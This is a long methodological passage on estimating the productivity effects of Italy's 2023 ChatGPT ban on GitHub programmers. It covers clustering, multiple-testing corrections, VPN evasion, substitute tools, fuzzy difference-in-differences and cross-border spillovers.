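A researcher who does not want to choose ρ can report the largest value at which the result is still significant. Readers can then judge whether Italy could plausibly be that much more volatile than the control countries.

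When there are few control countries but a long history of data, Italy's own past is more useful than comparisons with other countries. Alvarez and colleagues describe tests that rank the ban period among earlier periods. In the weekly estimates from Bonabi and colleagues, the first ban week is further from the average than any of the eight weeks before it. It is therefore the most extreme of nine weeks, which gives a p-value of 1/9, or 0.11. With 19 earlier weeks, the p-value could have been as low as 0.05. These tests assume that, without the ban, the ban weeks would have resembled earlier ones, which is hard to defend around Easter unless the earlier periods include other Easters.

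### When are user-level errors justified?

Clustering by user is reasonable if a researcher treats Italy's shock as a fixed fact about April 2023 instead of a random draw. The only remaining uncertainty is then about individuals, and both studies' standard errors measure it correctly, provided users' individual errors are independent.

The defence changes what the study estimates. Alvarez and colleagues show that the confidence interval then applies to the ban's effect plus the difference between the countries' shocks. It applies to the ban's effect alone only under parallel trends, when that difference is zero. The 2% to 10% range implied by Bonabi and colleagues' standard error therefore reflects only how much the estimate might have varied because of chance events in individual programmers' lives, and not the possibility that Italy as a whole had a slow month.

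Roth and colleagues recommend that researchers who use this approach also bound how far parallel trends could fail, for example with the limits based on M. An evaluator could then report the user-level interval as the uncertainty about individuals and widen it by the largest country shock that seems plausible.

### Forty chances to find something

Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If a ban had no effect at all, 40 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 87% of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky address this with the Romano–Wolf correction. They resample the data 1,000 times in a way that imitates a ban with no effect, and record the largest test statistic from each sample. The strongest real result counts as significant only if it exceeds most of those maximums. They then set that result aside and repeat the comparison for the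 next strongest.

The cruder Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The table compares the two for less experienced accounts. The uncorrected values follow from the published estimates and standard errors, and the last column corrects for all 40 tests.

| Outcome | Uncorrected | Romano–Wolf | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests merged | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
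| Lines added per merged pull request | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Commits and pull requests | 0.04 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Main measure of output | 0.07 | 0.179 | 1 |

The rise in the share of merged pull requests remains statistically significant after both corrections. The rise in output was already weak before them. On the main measure, it is not significant at the 10% level after either correction, but on the measure that counts only commits and pull requests, it is significant at that level after the Romano–Wolf correction.

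The published corrections look surprisingly mild. Correcting for multiple testing should raise p-values, but the corrected p-value for lines added is no higher than the original. An evaluator should probably put little weight on that outcome. The Bonferroni correction is too strict for outcomes this closely related, so the appropriate p-values may lie between the two columns.

Neither correction accounts for country shocks, because both start from standard errors clustered by user. The effect on the share of merged pull requests is still clearly significant after both corrections, but this is also the outcome that changed in the week before the ban. If country shocks added an error of about 0.005 to the estimate of 0.0118, the estimate would no longer be significant at the 5% level, even before any correction.

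Bonabi and colleagues report six main estimates, covering three outcomes during and after the ban, and do not correct them for multiple testing. With a Bonferroni correction, the drop in productivity is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but the p-value for the later increase in knowledge sharing rises from 0.04 to about 0.27. Dividing users by experience gives 18 more estimates. After correction, the 15% fall in productivity among the newest users is still clearly significant, but the changes in knowledge sharing and new languages among intermediate users are not.

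### Many studies of the same ban

Correcting for multiple tests within one paper does not account for tests in other papers. Suppose ten teams each test five independent outcomes of a ban that had no effect. On average they will find 2.5 results significant at the 5% level, and the teams that find nothing may never publish. Davidson Heath and colleagues studied this problem in finance, where many papers had reused the same few changes in regulation. They concluded in 2022 that many of the published results might be false positives.

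At least four analyses have already used GitHub data to study Italy's ban, and they differ in the outcomes they measure, their control countries and their dates. An evaluator planning another can reduce the risk of a chance finding by publishing the regression and the outcomes to be measured before looking at the data, and by counting the earlier tests when deciding how strong a result must be.

These studies all rely on the same ban in Italy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Italian programmers had an unusually slow April for some other reason, every team with good data would find a drop, however carefully it chose its users. Another study of the same weeks can reveal a coding error or a poor choice of controls, but only a ban in another place or at another time would provide an independent test of the effect.

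Several bans would also let researchers estimate uncertainty from the banned places themselves, without assuming that outcomes there vary as much as in the controls. One such test flips the signs of the estimated effects in every combination and checks how unusual the real average is among the resulting averages. With two banned places, its p-value cannot fall below 0.5, and Alvarez and colleagues note that the test needs at least six banned places to reach significance at the 5% level.

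## Did people in the banned country really lose the model?

All the estimates so far compare people in a banned country with people elsewhere, but someone living in Italy in April 2023 could still have been using ChatGPT. The order applied to OpenAI, not to its users. OpenAI complied by turning away visitors with Italian internet addresses, a method that TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* called a basic geoblock. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around such a block by routing traffic through another country, so the visitor appears to have a foreign address.

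In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person reported reaching ChatGPT through the Opera browser's VPN. Another also used Opera and kept a paid subscription throughout, although OpenAI had said it was cancelled. A third, an Italian living abroad, lost a subscription and blamed the Italian credit card used to pay for it. A study that assigns people to countries by their GitHub profile would wrongly count the first two as banned and the third as an unaffected control. After access returned, one person still could not resubscribe because OpenAI's site kept declining their cards.

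### How many people got around the block?

The best evidence on evasion comes from Google searches. Kreitmeir and Raschky collected data on VPN searches in 25 European Union countries for each working day from 13 March to 7 April. They used a form of synthetic control to predict what Italy's searches would have been without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, the Italian search measure was 52.2 percentage points above the prediction. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week.

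Google rescales VPN searches within each country and period so that the measure runs from 0 to 1, as Kreitmeir and Raschky explained in their 2023 paper. The same jump could therefore come from a few thousand people or a few million, and it does not mean that half of Italians looked for a VPN. Some people who searched will have given up, and anyone who already had a VPN for work or for foreign television had no need to search. The searches may have faded because people had found a way in or because they had lost interest.

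Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore also looked at Tor, free software that hides a user's address by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. The number of Italians connecting through ordinary relays hardly changed (up 0.6%, p = 0.86), but the number using bridges, which are relays missing from the public list, rose by about 10% (p = 0.04). They suggest that people chose bridges because these are harder for firewalls to recognise, which would lower the risk of being blocked from ChatGPT.

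That explanation doesn't fit how Tor works. A bridge is the first relay in the chain and hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider. ChatGPT's servers receive traffic only from the last relay, which is publicly listed whether or not the user connects through a bridge. Ordinary relays would have worked as well for reaching ChatGPT, and their use did not grow. The rise in bridge users might still come from people who didn't know that bridges gave no advantage in reaching ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence that many Italians reached ChatGPT through Tor.

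According to Silicon Scotland's *VPN downloads in Italy skyrocket by 400% after ChatGPT block*, Italians installed the ten most popular VPN apps a combined total of about 4,213 times a day in March. Installations were 121% above that level on the day OpenAI announced the block, 404% above it on 1 April, 359% on 2 April and 270% on 3 April. That makes about 49,000 extra installations in four days. The count leaves out VPNs that come with a browser, such as Opera's, and includes apps that people installed but never used for ChatGPT. A researcher cannot estimate the share of Italian programmers who kept access without knowing how many of them used ChatGPT and how many of the extra installations were theirs.

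### Is the first week free of evasion?

Bonabi and colleagues try to avoid the problem by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the ban. They reason that few people would have adopted a VPN by then, because the number with a workaround grows from week to week.

Evasion of the ban was probably not low even in the first week, though it may well have been lowest then. Of the four days with published figures, installations were highest on Saturday 1 April, the first day of that week. Searches peaked two days later. If most people who wanted a workaround had one by Tuesday, evasion was nearly as high in the first week as in each of the other three.

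The check also can't support the conclusion that Bonabi and colleagues draw from it. Productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over the whole ban, and they take this similarity as a sign that VPNs did not distort the result much. But if half of all users got around the block on the first day and kept their access until the end, both estimates would be half as large as they should be, and they would still be similar. Comparing the two periods can reveal growth in evasion, but not the amount that was present throughout.

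If more people got around the ban each week, the drop should shrink from week to week. It did shrink at first, from 7.9% to 2.9% and then 0.7%, but in the fourth week it was back at 7.4%. People who had found a way around the ban by the third week had no obvious reason to lose access in the fourth.

Kreitmeir and Raschky mention that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so evading the ban should have been easier at home than at work. A better test could use GitHub's timestamps to compare office hours with evenings among people who list an employer. A drop that appeared only in office hours would suggest that evasion mattered.

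### What else could Italians use?

The two teams disagree about whether Italians could use rival chatbots during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Europe yet, and conclude that Italians could not have switched to another general-purpose chatbot.

Bonabi and colleagues are right about Bard. In an article on alternatives to ChatGPT dated 1 April, Business24 (2023) told Italian readers that they could not yet use Bard. Google opened Bard to 180 countries and territories in May but left out the European Union (TNW, *Google releases Bard to the world*, 2023). Bard became available across Europe on 13 July, according to Google's announcement, *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023).

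Claude's case is less simple. Anthropic launched its own website and app for Claude in Europe in May 2024, according to Davies (2024), in *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe*. But other companies could offer Claude inside their products. On 3 April 2023 Antonio (2023), a member of an Italian mailing list, advised people to try Poe instead of a VPN. Poe was a service from the company Quora that gave access to several models, including two versions of Claude, GPT-4 and ChatGPT itself. One person's advice does not prove that Poe worked from Italy that day, but it shows why a product's launch date is a poor guide to who could use the model behind it. (The Irish Times' *Anthropic launches its Claude assistant in Europe* (2024) notes that even Anthropic's interface for developers arrived in Europe before its app.)

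Microsoft's Bing is a clearer problem for Bonabi and colleagues, who leave it out of their check. Its chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and still worked after the block. Business24 listed it alongside Perplexity, YouChat and ChatSonic, and called it ChatGPT's closest relative. An Italian programmer who lost ChatGPT on Friday could therefore have switched to a similar chatbot by Monday.

Programmers could also use OpenAI's API, an option most other people lacked. The blogger ndurner reported that the block did not affect the API, including access to GPT-4, and that a colleague had confirmed a tool built on it still worked. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, an Italian developer said they had used the API to write several small ChatGPT-like apps for everyday work, and worried more about people who could not code. GitHub users were among the people best able to replace ChatGPT, so they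 are an unusually poor group in which to look for the effect of losing it.

| Tool | Open to people in Italy in April 2023? | How it differed from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | No | Another company's chatbot |
| Claude's own app | No | Another company's chatbot |
| Poe | Probably | Offered several models, including ChatGPT |
| Bing's chatbot | Yes | Similar technology, built around web search |
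| OpenAI's API | Yes | Required some programming, or an app that someone else had written |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | Completed code as the programmer typed, with no general chat |

### Did programmers switch to Copilot?

Copilot is the only substitute that either team tested. Bonabi and colleagues doubt that many volunteers would have paid for it, although GitHub gave it free to students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. To check, they separated projects written entirely in programming languages that Copilot fully supported from those written entirely in other languages. If Italians had replaced ChatGPT with Copilot, the ban should have done less damage to projects in the supported languages.

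| Change during the ban | Supported languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | −5.2% | −8.5% |
| Knowledge sharing | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| New programming languages | −16.2% | −8.7% |

The drop in productivity was about 40% smaller where Copilot could help, as we would expect if developers had substituted it for ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues consider the two results similar and find no evidence of substitution. The difference is well within the margin of error, but that margin is so wide that the test was unlikely to detect substitution. If the two sets of projects are independent, their drops would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The gap would have been only 8.5 points even if Copilot had completely made up for the loss of ChatGPT in the supported languages.

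Another weakness of the comparison is that ChatGPT was probably more useful in the languages Copilot supported, because those languages are popular and there is plenty of code to train on. Programmers who used them may have lost more help in the ban but also replaced more of it with Copilot. These effects could cancel out, leaving similar drops in both groups despite heavy use of Copilot.

### From the average to the people who lost access

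Evasion and non-use both make the average effect smaller than the effect on someone who was cut off. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists both among the limitations of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study. If the ban affected nobody else, the arithmetic is simple:

average effect = share who lost access × effect on each person who lost it

Suppose that 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and half of them kept access through a VPN or some other route. Then 15% lost it. If they had been producing 15% of all output, a 6.4% drop overall means that each of them produced 6.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 43%, less. Other shares give very different answers:

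| Share of output from people who lost access | Implied drop for those people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 128% (impossible) |
| 15% | 43% |
| 31% | 21% |
| 50% | 13% |

Randomised trials have measured how similar tools affect individuals, so they help check whether an estimate is believable. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Losing that gain would reduce output by 21% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26). They also cite an online experiment in which people with Copilot finished a single programming task about 56% faster. The field experiment is the better guide to ordinary work, and the estimated loss of 43% is about twice the loss it implies.

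If the people who lost access each produced 21% less, they would have to account for 31% of Italian output to explain the 6.4% drop. If half of users evaded the ban, users as a whole would have to account for 62%, which is a lot for a chatbot that was four months old. But these are shares of output, not of people, because Bonabi and colleagues used Poisson regression, which gives more weight to programmers who produce more. A minority of very active programmers could produce most of the commits, and they may also have been the first to adopt ChatGPT.

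The 6.4% estimate is also uncertain. Dividing both ends of its 95% interval by 0.15 gives a loss per person of about 15% to 70%, which includes the 21% from the field experiment. The check therefore doesn't refute the estimate, but it makes a drop of 3% or 4% more plausible than one of 8% or 9%.

It also makes Kreitmeir and Raschky's null result less reassuring. Their interval for the share of active accounts includes falls of up to 3.8%. If 15% of account activity came from people who lost access, those people could have been 25% less likely to be active on a given day, and the study might still have found no significant change.

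### When is it safe to divide?

The division becomes less reliable when use of the model is also changing in the control country. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, study this situation, in which a policy changes how many people use something without moving a whole country from full use to none. Researchers commonly estimate the effect per person with the ratio

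(change in Italian output − change in French output) ÷ (change in Italian use − change in French use)

This equals the effect on the Italians who lost access only if three conditions hold. Parallel trends must hold, as in any difference-in-differences study. The model's effect must stay the same over time. And French use must either hold steady or change only among people who gain as much from the model as the Italians who lost it.

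The invented cases below show what happens when these extra conditions fail. Every programmer would finish 100 tasks without the chatbot, and each user finishes 20 more with it. The ban cuts the share of Italian programmers who use it from 30% to 15%. The share of French programmers who use it at the start is 30% in the first and third cases and 50% in the second.

| What else happens | DiD in output | DiD in use | Estimated loss per person | True loss |
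|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.0 tasks | −15 points | 20 | 20 |
| The chatbot's benefit grows from 20 tasks to 22 | −3.7 tasks | −15 points | 24.7 | 22 |
| French use rises to 35%, and the new users gain only 10 tasks each | −3.5 tasks | −20 points | 17.5 | 20 |

In the second case, the improvement helps more people in France than in Italy, and the calculation wrongly counts the difference as an effect of the ban. This could easily have happened in April 2023, because GPT-4 had been available only since mid-March and its users were presumably still learning what it could do. The third case is just as plausible, since ChatGPT was spreading everywhere and late adopters may gain less from it than early ones.

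De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose a corrected ratio that applies when use in the control country is stable. It measures the change in output separately for French users and French non-users, and adds each change to the earlier output of Italians of the same type. In the second case, this gives the correct loss of 22 tasks. However, it requires records of who was using the model before the ban, which GitHub doesn't have.

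*Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) uses the original ratio to estimate the effect on a slightly different group, everyone whose use the ban changed. This includes an Italian who would have started using ChatGPT in April if not for the ban. The effect no longer has to be constant over time, but output and use must both have been on parallel trends. Neither approach helps much with Italy, because nobody measured use in either country. An evaluator with access to a company's usage logs could measure it, ideally along with a survey of people who might have switched to other products.

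### Does evasion make the estimate a lower bound?

Kreitmeir and Raschky call their results a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect because some people evaded the ban, and Bonabi and colleagues say that VPN use would lead them to underestimate the effect. Both would be right if people who got around the block carried on exactly as before. But finding and setting up a workaround takes time, and the lost time is an effect of the ban that has nothing to do with how useful the chatbot is.

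In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the apparent 50% fall in releases to time spent getting around the ban. In their 2024 paper, they still warn that such adjustment disrupts work, although they also call their results a lower bound.

Whether the claim holds depends on how long the study lasts and how much the chatbot matters. Suppose 30 of 100 programmers used the chatbot, 15 of them lost access, and the other 15 each spent two working hours finding a way around the ban. Those two hours are 6.25% of each person's working time in a study of four eight-hour days, but 1.25% in a study of four 40-hour weeks.

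| Effect of losing the chatbot on a user's output | Average effect if all 30 had lost it | Measured over four days | Measured over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | −6.0% | −3.9% | −3.2% |
| −2% | −0.6% | −1.2% | −0.5% |
| +2% | +0.6% | −0.6% | +0.1% |

If the chatbot is very useful, as in the top row, the estimate is a lower bound over either period. If it is only slightly useful, the four-day estimate is twice the true effect. In the bottom row, the chatbot slows people down, but the four-day study finds a drop in output after the ban, which makes the chatbot look helpful.

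The claim is therefore safer for the four-week study than for the four-day one. Some people also set up their VPN over the first weekend, which would have taken up less of their working time. Lost time cannot explain a rise in output, such as the one Kreitmeir and Raschky report for less experienced programmers. If that rise was real, hours spent on workarounds would have made it look smaller. But if Italian output fell partly because of a holiday or some other local shock, the estimate could still be too large, however many people used a VPN.

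### Compared with what?

Even among people who stayed cut off, the ban measures the difference between ChatGPT and whatever they used instead. Suppose a programmer finishes 14 tasks a week with ChatGPT, 13 with Bing's chatbot and 12 with no chatbot. After losing ChatGPT, this person finishes one fewer task a week if they switch to Bing and two fewer if they use no chatbot. An evaluator needs the first number to predict what would happen if a company withdrew one product, and the second to learn what chatbots in general do for programmers. A ban on a single product gives the second number only if people have nothing similar to turn to.

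The same ban today would probably produce a smaller drop, even if ChatGPT has become more useful. Bard and Claude have both become available in Europe since then, so Italians would have closer replacements. A small effect can therefore mean either that a model does little for its users or that competing models can do nearly as much for them.

Losing a tool can also have a different effect from never having had it. Bonabi and colleagues prefer to study the loss because a sudden ban avoids self-selection. But studying a ban measures what happens to people who have already built habits around the tool, and the effect of losing it may not be the reverse of the effect of adopting it.

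Dependence on the model would make the loss larger than the original gain. Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which learners who had practised with a chatbot did worse on an exam without it than learners who had never had it. Similarly, a programmer who went from 12 tasks to 14 with ChatGPT might drop to 11 without it, having lost practice at solving problems alone or started a project that was too hard without help. The measured loss would then be three tasks, although ChatGPT had added only two.

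Lasting benefits would have the opposite effect. Someone who learned a new technique from ChatGPT, or saved its best answers, might still finish 13 tasks without it, so the measured loss from the ban would be only one task. Four months of use is probably long enough for some of both.

The length of a ban also matters. People who have lost practice should recover over time, while saved answers become less useful as new problems come up. Four weeks may have been too short for either change to show, especially since Italians knew from mid-April that ChatGPT might soon return and so had little reason to relearn old skills. To find out what adoption does, an evaluator would need a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen people who have never used it. The evaluator could then take it away to measure the effect of losing it in the same people.

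## Do the effects of a ban cross the border?

Italy's ban could also have changed the work of people in France who never lost ChatGPT. A French programmer waiting for code from an Italian colleague would have produced less if the colleague worked more slowly without the chatbot. French output would then no longer show what would have happened in Italy without a ban.

Difference-in-differences assumes that the ban's effects did not cross the border. According to *Estimating Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers* (Clarke, 2017), the statistician David Cox called this condition "no interference between different units" in 1958, and it later became part of what Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). A study of Italy needs only a weaker version. Italians may affect one another, because the ban covered them all, but the ban must not change output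 in the control countries.

### How spillovers bias the estimate

Let S be the average effect of Italy's ban on programmers in France. If both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, then

DiD = (trend + ATT) − (trend + S) = ATT − S

The estimate is the effect in Italy minus the effect on the controls. It can be too large or too small:

| Commits per person | Effect in Italy | Effect in France | Estimate |
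|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| French rivals gain work | −5 | +1 | −6 |
| French teammates lose output | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| France loses more than Italy | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The last case is unlikely for a chatbot, but Sato and Sugasawa (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks* that spillovers can reverse an estimate's sign in this way.

A spillover usually affects only some of the controls. Clarke shows that the bias is then the effect on those controls, multiplied by their share of the control group, with the sign reversed. If one French programmer in ten works with Italians and loses 2 commits, S is −0.2 and the estimate shrinks from −5 to −4.8.

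Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers*, adds that the effect in Italy combines the direct effect of losing the chatbot with spillovers from other Italians losing it. An Italian developer might make 4 fewer commits without the chatbot and 1 fewer because Italian colleagues are slower too. The estimate of −5 is correct for a national ban, but it overstates the loss if OpenAI closed only that developer's account.

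### How Italy's ban could reach France

*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers between connected people from competitive spillovers between market rivals. Programmers are exposed to both, and the two often bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Shared software projects are the most direct connection. If French teammates wait for an Italian's code or review, their output falls too, and the estimated drop is too small. If they take over the Italian's tasks, their output rises, and the estimated drop is too large. An Italian could also ask a French colleague to put a question to ChatGPT. That would reduce the loss in Italy and take some of the colleague's time, and both effects would shrink the estimate.

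The table uses Kreitmeir and Raschky's published averages to estimate roughly how much work passes through such projects. Each share is the number of days on which an account did a kind of work in a repository with contributors from both Italy and the control countries, divided by all the days on which an account did that kind of work.

| Kind of work | Share in repositories with both groups |
|---|---|
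| Any output | 4% |
| Opening pull requests | 11% |
| Closing issues | 14% |
| Commenting | 25% |

These shares are approximate, because an account that worked in two shared repositories on one day counts twice and the data cover only people who worked in several repositories. But they suggest that the ban's effect on foreign teammates could hardly distort the results for output. If the ban had cut those teammates' output in shared projects by 10%, the controls' total output would have fallen by only about 0.4%. Comments and reviews are more exposed to this effect, so the results for knowledge sharing are less certain.

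Competition between firms and freelancers would make the estimated drop too large, because clients who leave a slow Italian supplier may hire a French one. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention fears at the time that the ban would make Italian developers less competitive. But four weeks is a short time to change suppliers, and much paid work happens in private repositories, which neither study counts as output.

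Competition from French and Portuguese accounts would explain less than a quarter of the 6.4% drop that Bonabi and colleagues report, even if those accounts had picked up every action that Italians lost. Before matching, they produced about three times as much in total as the Italian accounts, so a true Italian drop of 4.9% would have raised their output by 1.6%. The ratio would then be 0.951 ÷ 1.016 = 0.936, which matches the reported drop. In reality, some of the work would have gone to other countries, making the share explained by competition smaller.

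Question-and-answer sites could bias the result either way. Bonabi and colleagues cite a study by Burtch and colleagues that found people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch. Some Italians may have gone back to the site during the ban. The public answers to their questions would also help French readers, making the estimated drop too large. But the same volunteers would have more questions to answer, so French users would wait longer, making the estimated drop too small. Both effects are probably tiny, because Italians are a small part of the site's audience.

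People in France also use software and tutorials made in Italy. If an Italian team fixes its package late, French programmers who depend on it may lose time, which would make the estimated drop too small. Most could keep using the existing version for four weeks, so this matters more for a long ban than for a short one.

Neither team directly measured the ban's effects outside Italy. Bonabi and colleagues checked what Italians used during the ban, not whether the ban changed anything in France or Portugal. Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped one control country at a time, which would reveal a spillover only if it affected some of those countries much more than others.

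### Comparing people who share projects

Kreitmeir and Raschky analyzed shared projects to solve a different problem. Italians may work on harder or easier software than other people, so the researchers held project difficulty constant by comparing each person with themselves in the same repository.

Among experienced users, whose accounts dated from before 2017, the ban lowered the chance of output in a given repository on a given day by 0.27 percentage points (standard error 0.14), about a fifth of the 1.36% average. The chance of closing an issue fell by 0.16 points, more than half of the 0.30% average.

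But these controls are the people most exposed to Italian colleagues. The problem is clearest for issues. If a French colleague closes an issue that an Italian would have closed, the Italian count falls by one and the French count rises by one. This adds two to the estimated drop, although the project closes the same number of issues. If the Italians instead slowed their French colleagues down, the true drop would be larger than the estimate.

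The result for shared projects is also weak evidence about a person's total output. With the separate time trends left out, as in Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate for shared projects, experienced Italians' daily chance of output across all their repositories rose by a statistically insignificant 0.52 percentage points. Some may have spent less time on shared projects and more on their own, or the difference between the two results may be noise.

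Italians also became more likely to comment in shared repositories, by 0.27 percentage points from an average of 1.93% (standard error 0.13). They may have been asking colleagues what they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. If the colleagues replied, their comments rose too, and the estimate understates the increase. However, this is one significant result among many tests, and there was no clear change in commenting when all repositories were included.

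It is also unclear whether the regression compared the Italians with their foreign colleagues. The notes to these results list constants for each person in each repository and for each day of the week, but none for calendar dates. Each weekday occurs once before the ban and once after it, so the weekday constants cannot absorb a change between the two weeks. If the list is complete, the foreign colleagues do not affect the estimate, which is just the Italians' own change after the ban. The approach of Easter would bias that estimate, although spillovers to France would not. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky's main equation includes date constants, so the notes may just omit them.

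Even with date constants, the regression would compare Italians with the average foreign contributor across all repositories, not with teammates on the same project that day. If projects with many Italians had deadlines in late March, the quiet week afterwards would look like an effect of the ban. A separate constant for each repository on each date would fix this, but the estimate would then rely entirely on comparing teammates, among whom spillovers are most likely.

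### Using controls with different exposure

A better design separates the controls who are exposed to Italy from those who are not. In this invented example, half of the French programmers have Italian teammates:

| Group | Change in commits per person |
|---|---|
| Italian programmers | −4 |
| French programmers with Italian teammates | −1 |
| Other French programmers | +1 |

French output is unchanged on average, so the ordinary estimate is −4. If the ban did not affect the last group, that group's change shows that everyone's output would have risen by 1 without the ban. The effect in Italy is then −5, and the spillover onto exposed French programmers is −2.

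Clarke estimates both effects in one regression by adding a term for exposed controls. In the notation used for the two-way fixed effects regression, this is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + θRᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Rᵢₜ equals 1 for exposed controls during the ban and 0 otherwise. In the example, β is −5 and θ is −2. Parallel trends now has to hold for all three groups. That needs checking, because people with foreign teammates are unusual. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, 62% of the accounts in shared repositories dated from before 2017, compared with 49% of the full sample, and they had an average of 50 followers instead of 29.

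Researchers often don't know how far a spillover reaches. Clarke divides the controls into bands by distance and adds them to the regression one at a time, starting with the nearest, until the next band shows no effect. He chooses the width of the bands by testing which width best predicts observations left out of the regression. When he applied this method to American states that banned texting while driving, he found that fatal accidents also changed in counties without a ban up to 30 kilometres away. The change was in the same direction as in counties with a ban, so treating these nearby counties as unaffected would make the bans look less effective than they were.

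The method works only if the effect fades with distance and leaves some people unaffected. It can also stop too early when noisy data keep a real effect in a band from being statistically significant. Clarke compares the test to checking trends before a policy begins, in that passing either one is necessary but does not prove that the assumption holds.

Evaluators can check for spillovers between countries by comparing Italy first with a closely connected control group and then with a distant one. If the two estimates are similar, spillovers are probably small, unless both groups are equally exposed to them. If the estimates differ, the cause could be a spillover or a difference in trends. For example, Japanese programmers have fewer Italian teammates than French programmers do, but they also have different public holidays, which could affect the estimates too.

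Dropping the exposed controls is simpler and may remove only a few people. In *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues (2026) studied 464 open-source projects related to cybersecurity. They found that 36 contributors, or 0.34%, did half of the work that crossed between project communities. These were not national communities, but if work between countries is as concentrated, removing a few hundred accounts could eliminate much of the direct exposure. Those accounts may also be among the most productive, in which case removing them would make the controls less like the Italians. The evaluator should identify the accounts from collaboration before the ban, because the ban may change who works with whom.

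Researchers can also model how exposed each person is. Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference*, describe a common approach that records whether a person is under the policy and how many of their direct contacts are. A French programmer with three Italian teammates would have an exposure of three. Researchers can then compare people with the same exposure on both sides of the border to separate the effect of losing access from the effect of having contacts who lost it. For Italy, such people may be hard to find, since most Italians probably work mainly with Italians and most French programmers with none.

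Simply counting a person's Italian contacts can also be wrong, because one Italian who approves every change to a project may matter more than ten who fix spelling mistakes. Sato and Sugasawa include the treatment status of each of a person's nearest contacts separately, so they don't have to choose a rule for combining them in advance. They also estimate the outward effect, which is how much one person's treatment changes the average outcome of that person's contacts. Their method needs more data, and they recommend the simpler approach when researchers know how the spillover works.

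Applying these methods to Bonabi and colleagues' weekly counts would require a version for Poisson regression. *A Simple Approach to Staggered Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers* (Fiorini, Lee and Pfeifer, 2024) provides one that also allows for policies that start on different dates.

### Which people are close to Italy?

Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's neighbours as controls. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, which helps the comparison, but they also tend to have closer ties, which makes spillovers more likely.

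Distance is a reasonable measure of exposure for drivers, who have to travel by road, but it works less well for programmers. A programmer in Nice, close to the Italian border, may have no Italian colleagues, while one in Lille may work with Italians every day. Distance still matters to some extent, as *Coding Together at Scale* (2014) found that GitHub users were more likely to follow people who lived nearby.

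Clarke's method works with any measurable kind of distance, so an evaluator can choose one that fits the suspected spillover:

| Suspected spillover | Possible measure of exposure |
|---|---|
| Teammates wait or take over tasks | Repositories shared with Italians before the ban |
| Clients change supplier | Trade in software services with Italy |
| Readers miss answers or tutorials | Use of Italian-language sites |
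| Users wait for fixes to a package | Number of Italian-run packages that a project needs |

The same person can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a programmer in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, may read Italian tutorials but have no Italian teammates.

For whole countries, an evaluator could start with GitHub's *Economy collaborators* data, which count the code uploads and pull requests that developers in one economy send to repositories owned by people in another, wherever at least 100 developers do so. The evaluator could divide each country's contributions to Italian repositories by its total activity and prefer controls with a low share. These ties do not depend only on distance. According to GitHub, Henry Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how common colonial histories influence collaboration between countries. Portuguese programmers might therefore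 have closer ties to Brazil than to Italy, which would make Portugal a less exposed control than its location suggests.

Researchers should use a measure of collaboration from shortly before the ban, because collaboration changes quickly. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) shows that contributions across borders grew by 9% in the first quarter of 2023, the third-fastest quarterly growth since 2020. That quarter ended on the day OpenAI blocked Italian users.

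### Effects that reach everyone

Even a perfect estimate of the effect in Italy would not give the ban's total effect, because it leaves out any effect elsewhere. The next table shows a hypothetical case with 20,000 programmers in Italy and 60,000 in the control countries.

| What happens | Change per Italian | Change per person elsewhere | DiD estimate | Total change in commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
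| Shared software arrives late | −6 | −1 | −5 | −180,000 |
| Clients move abroad | −6 | +2 | −8 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimate by the number of Italians gives a loss of 100,000 commits in the first case and 160,000 in the second. The first figure is too small because it leaves out the one commit that each person lost. The second looks like a large loss, but the work only moved to another country. To find the total, an evaluator also has to estimate the change in the control countries, using people the ban did not affect.

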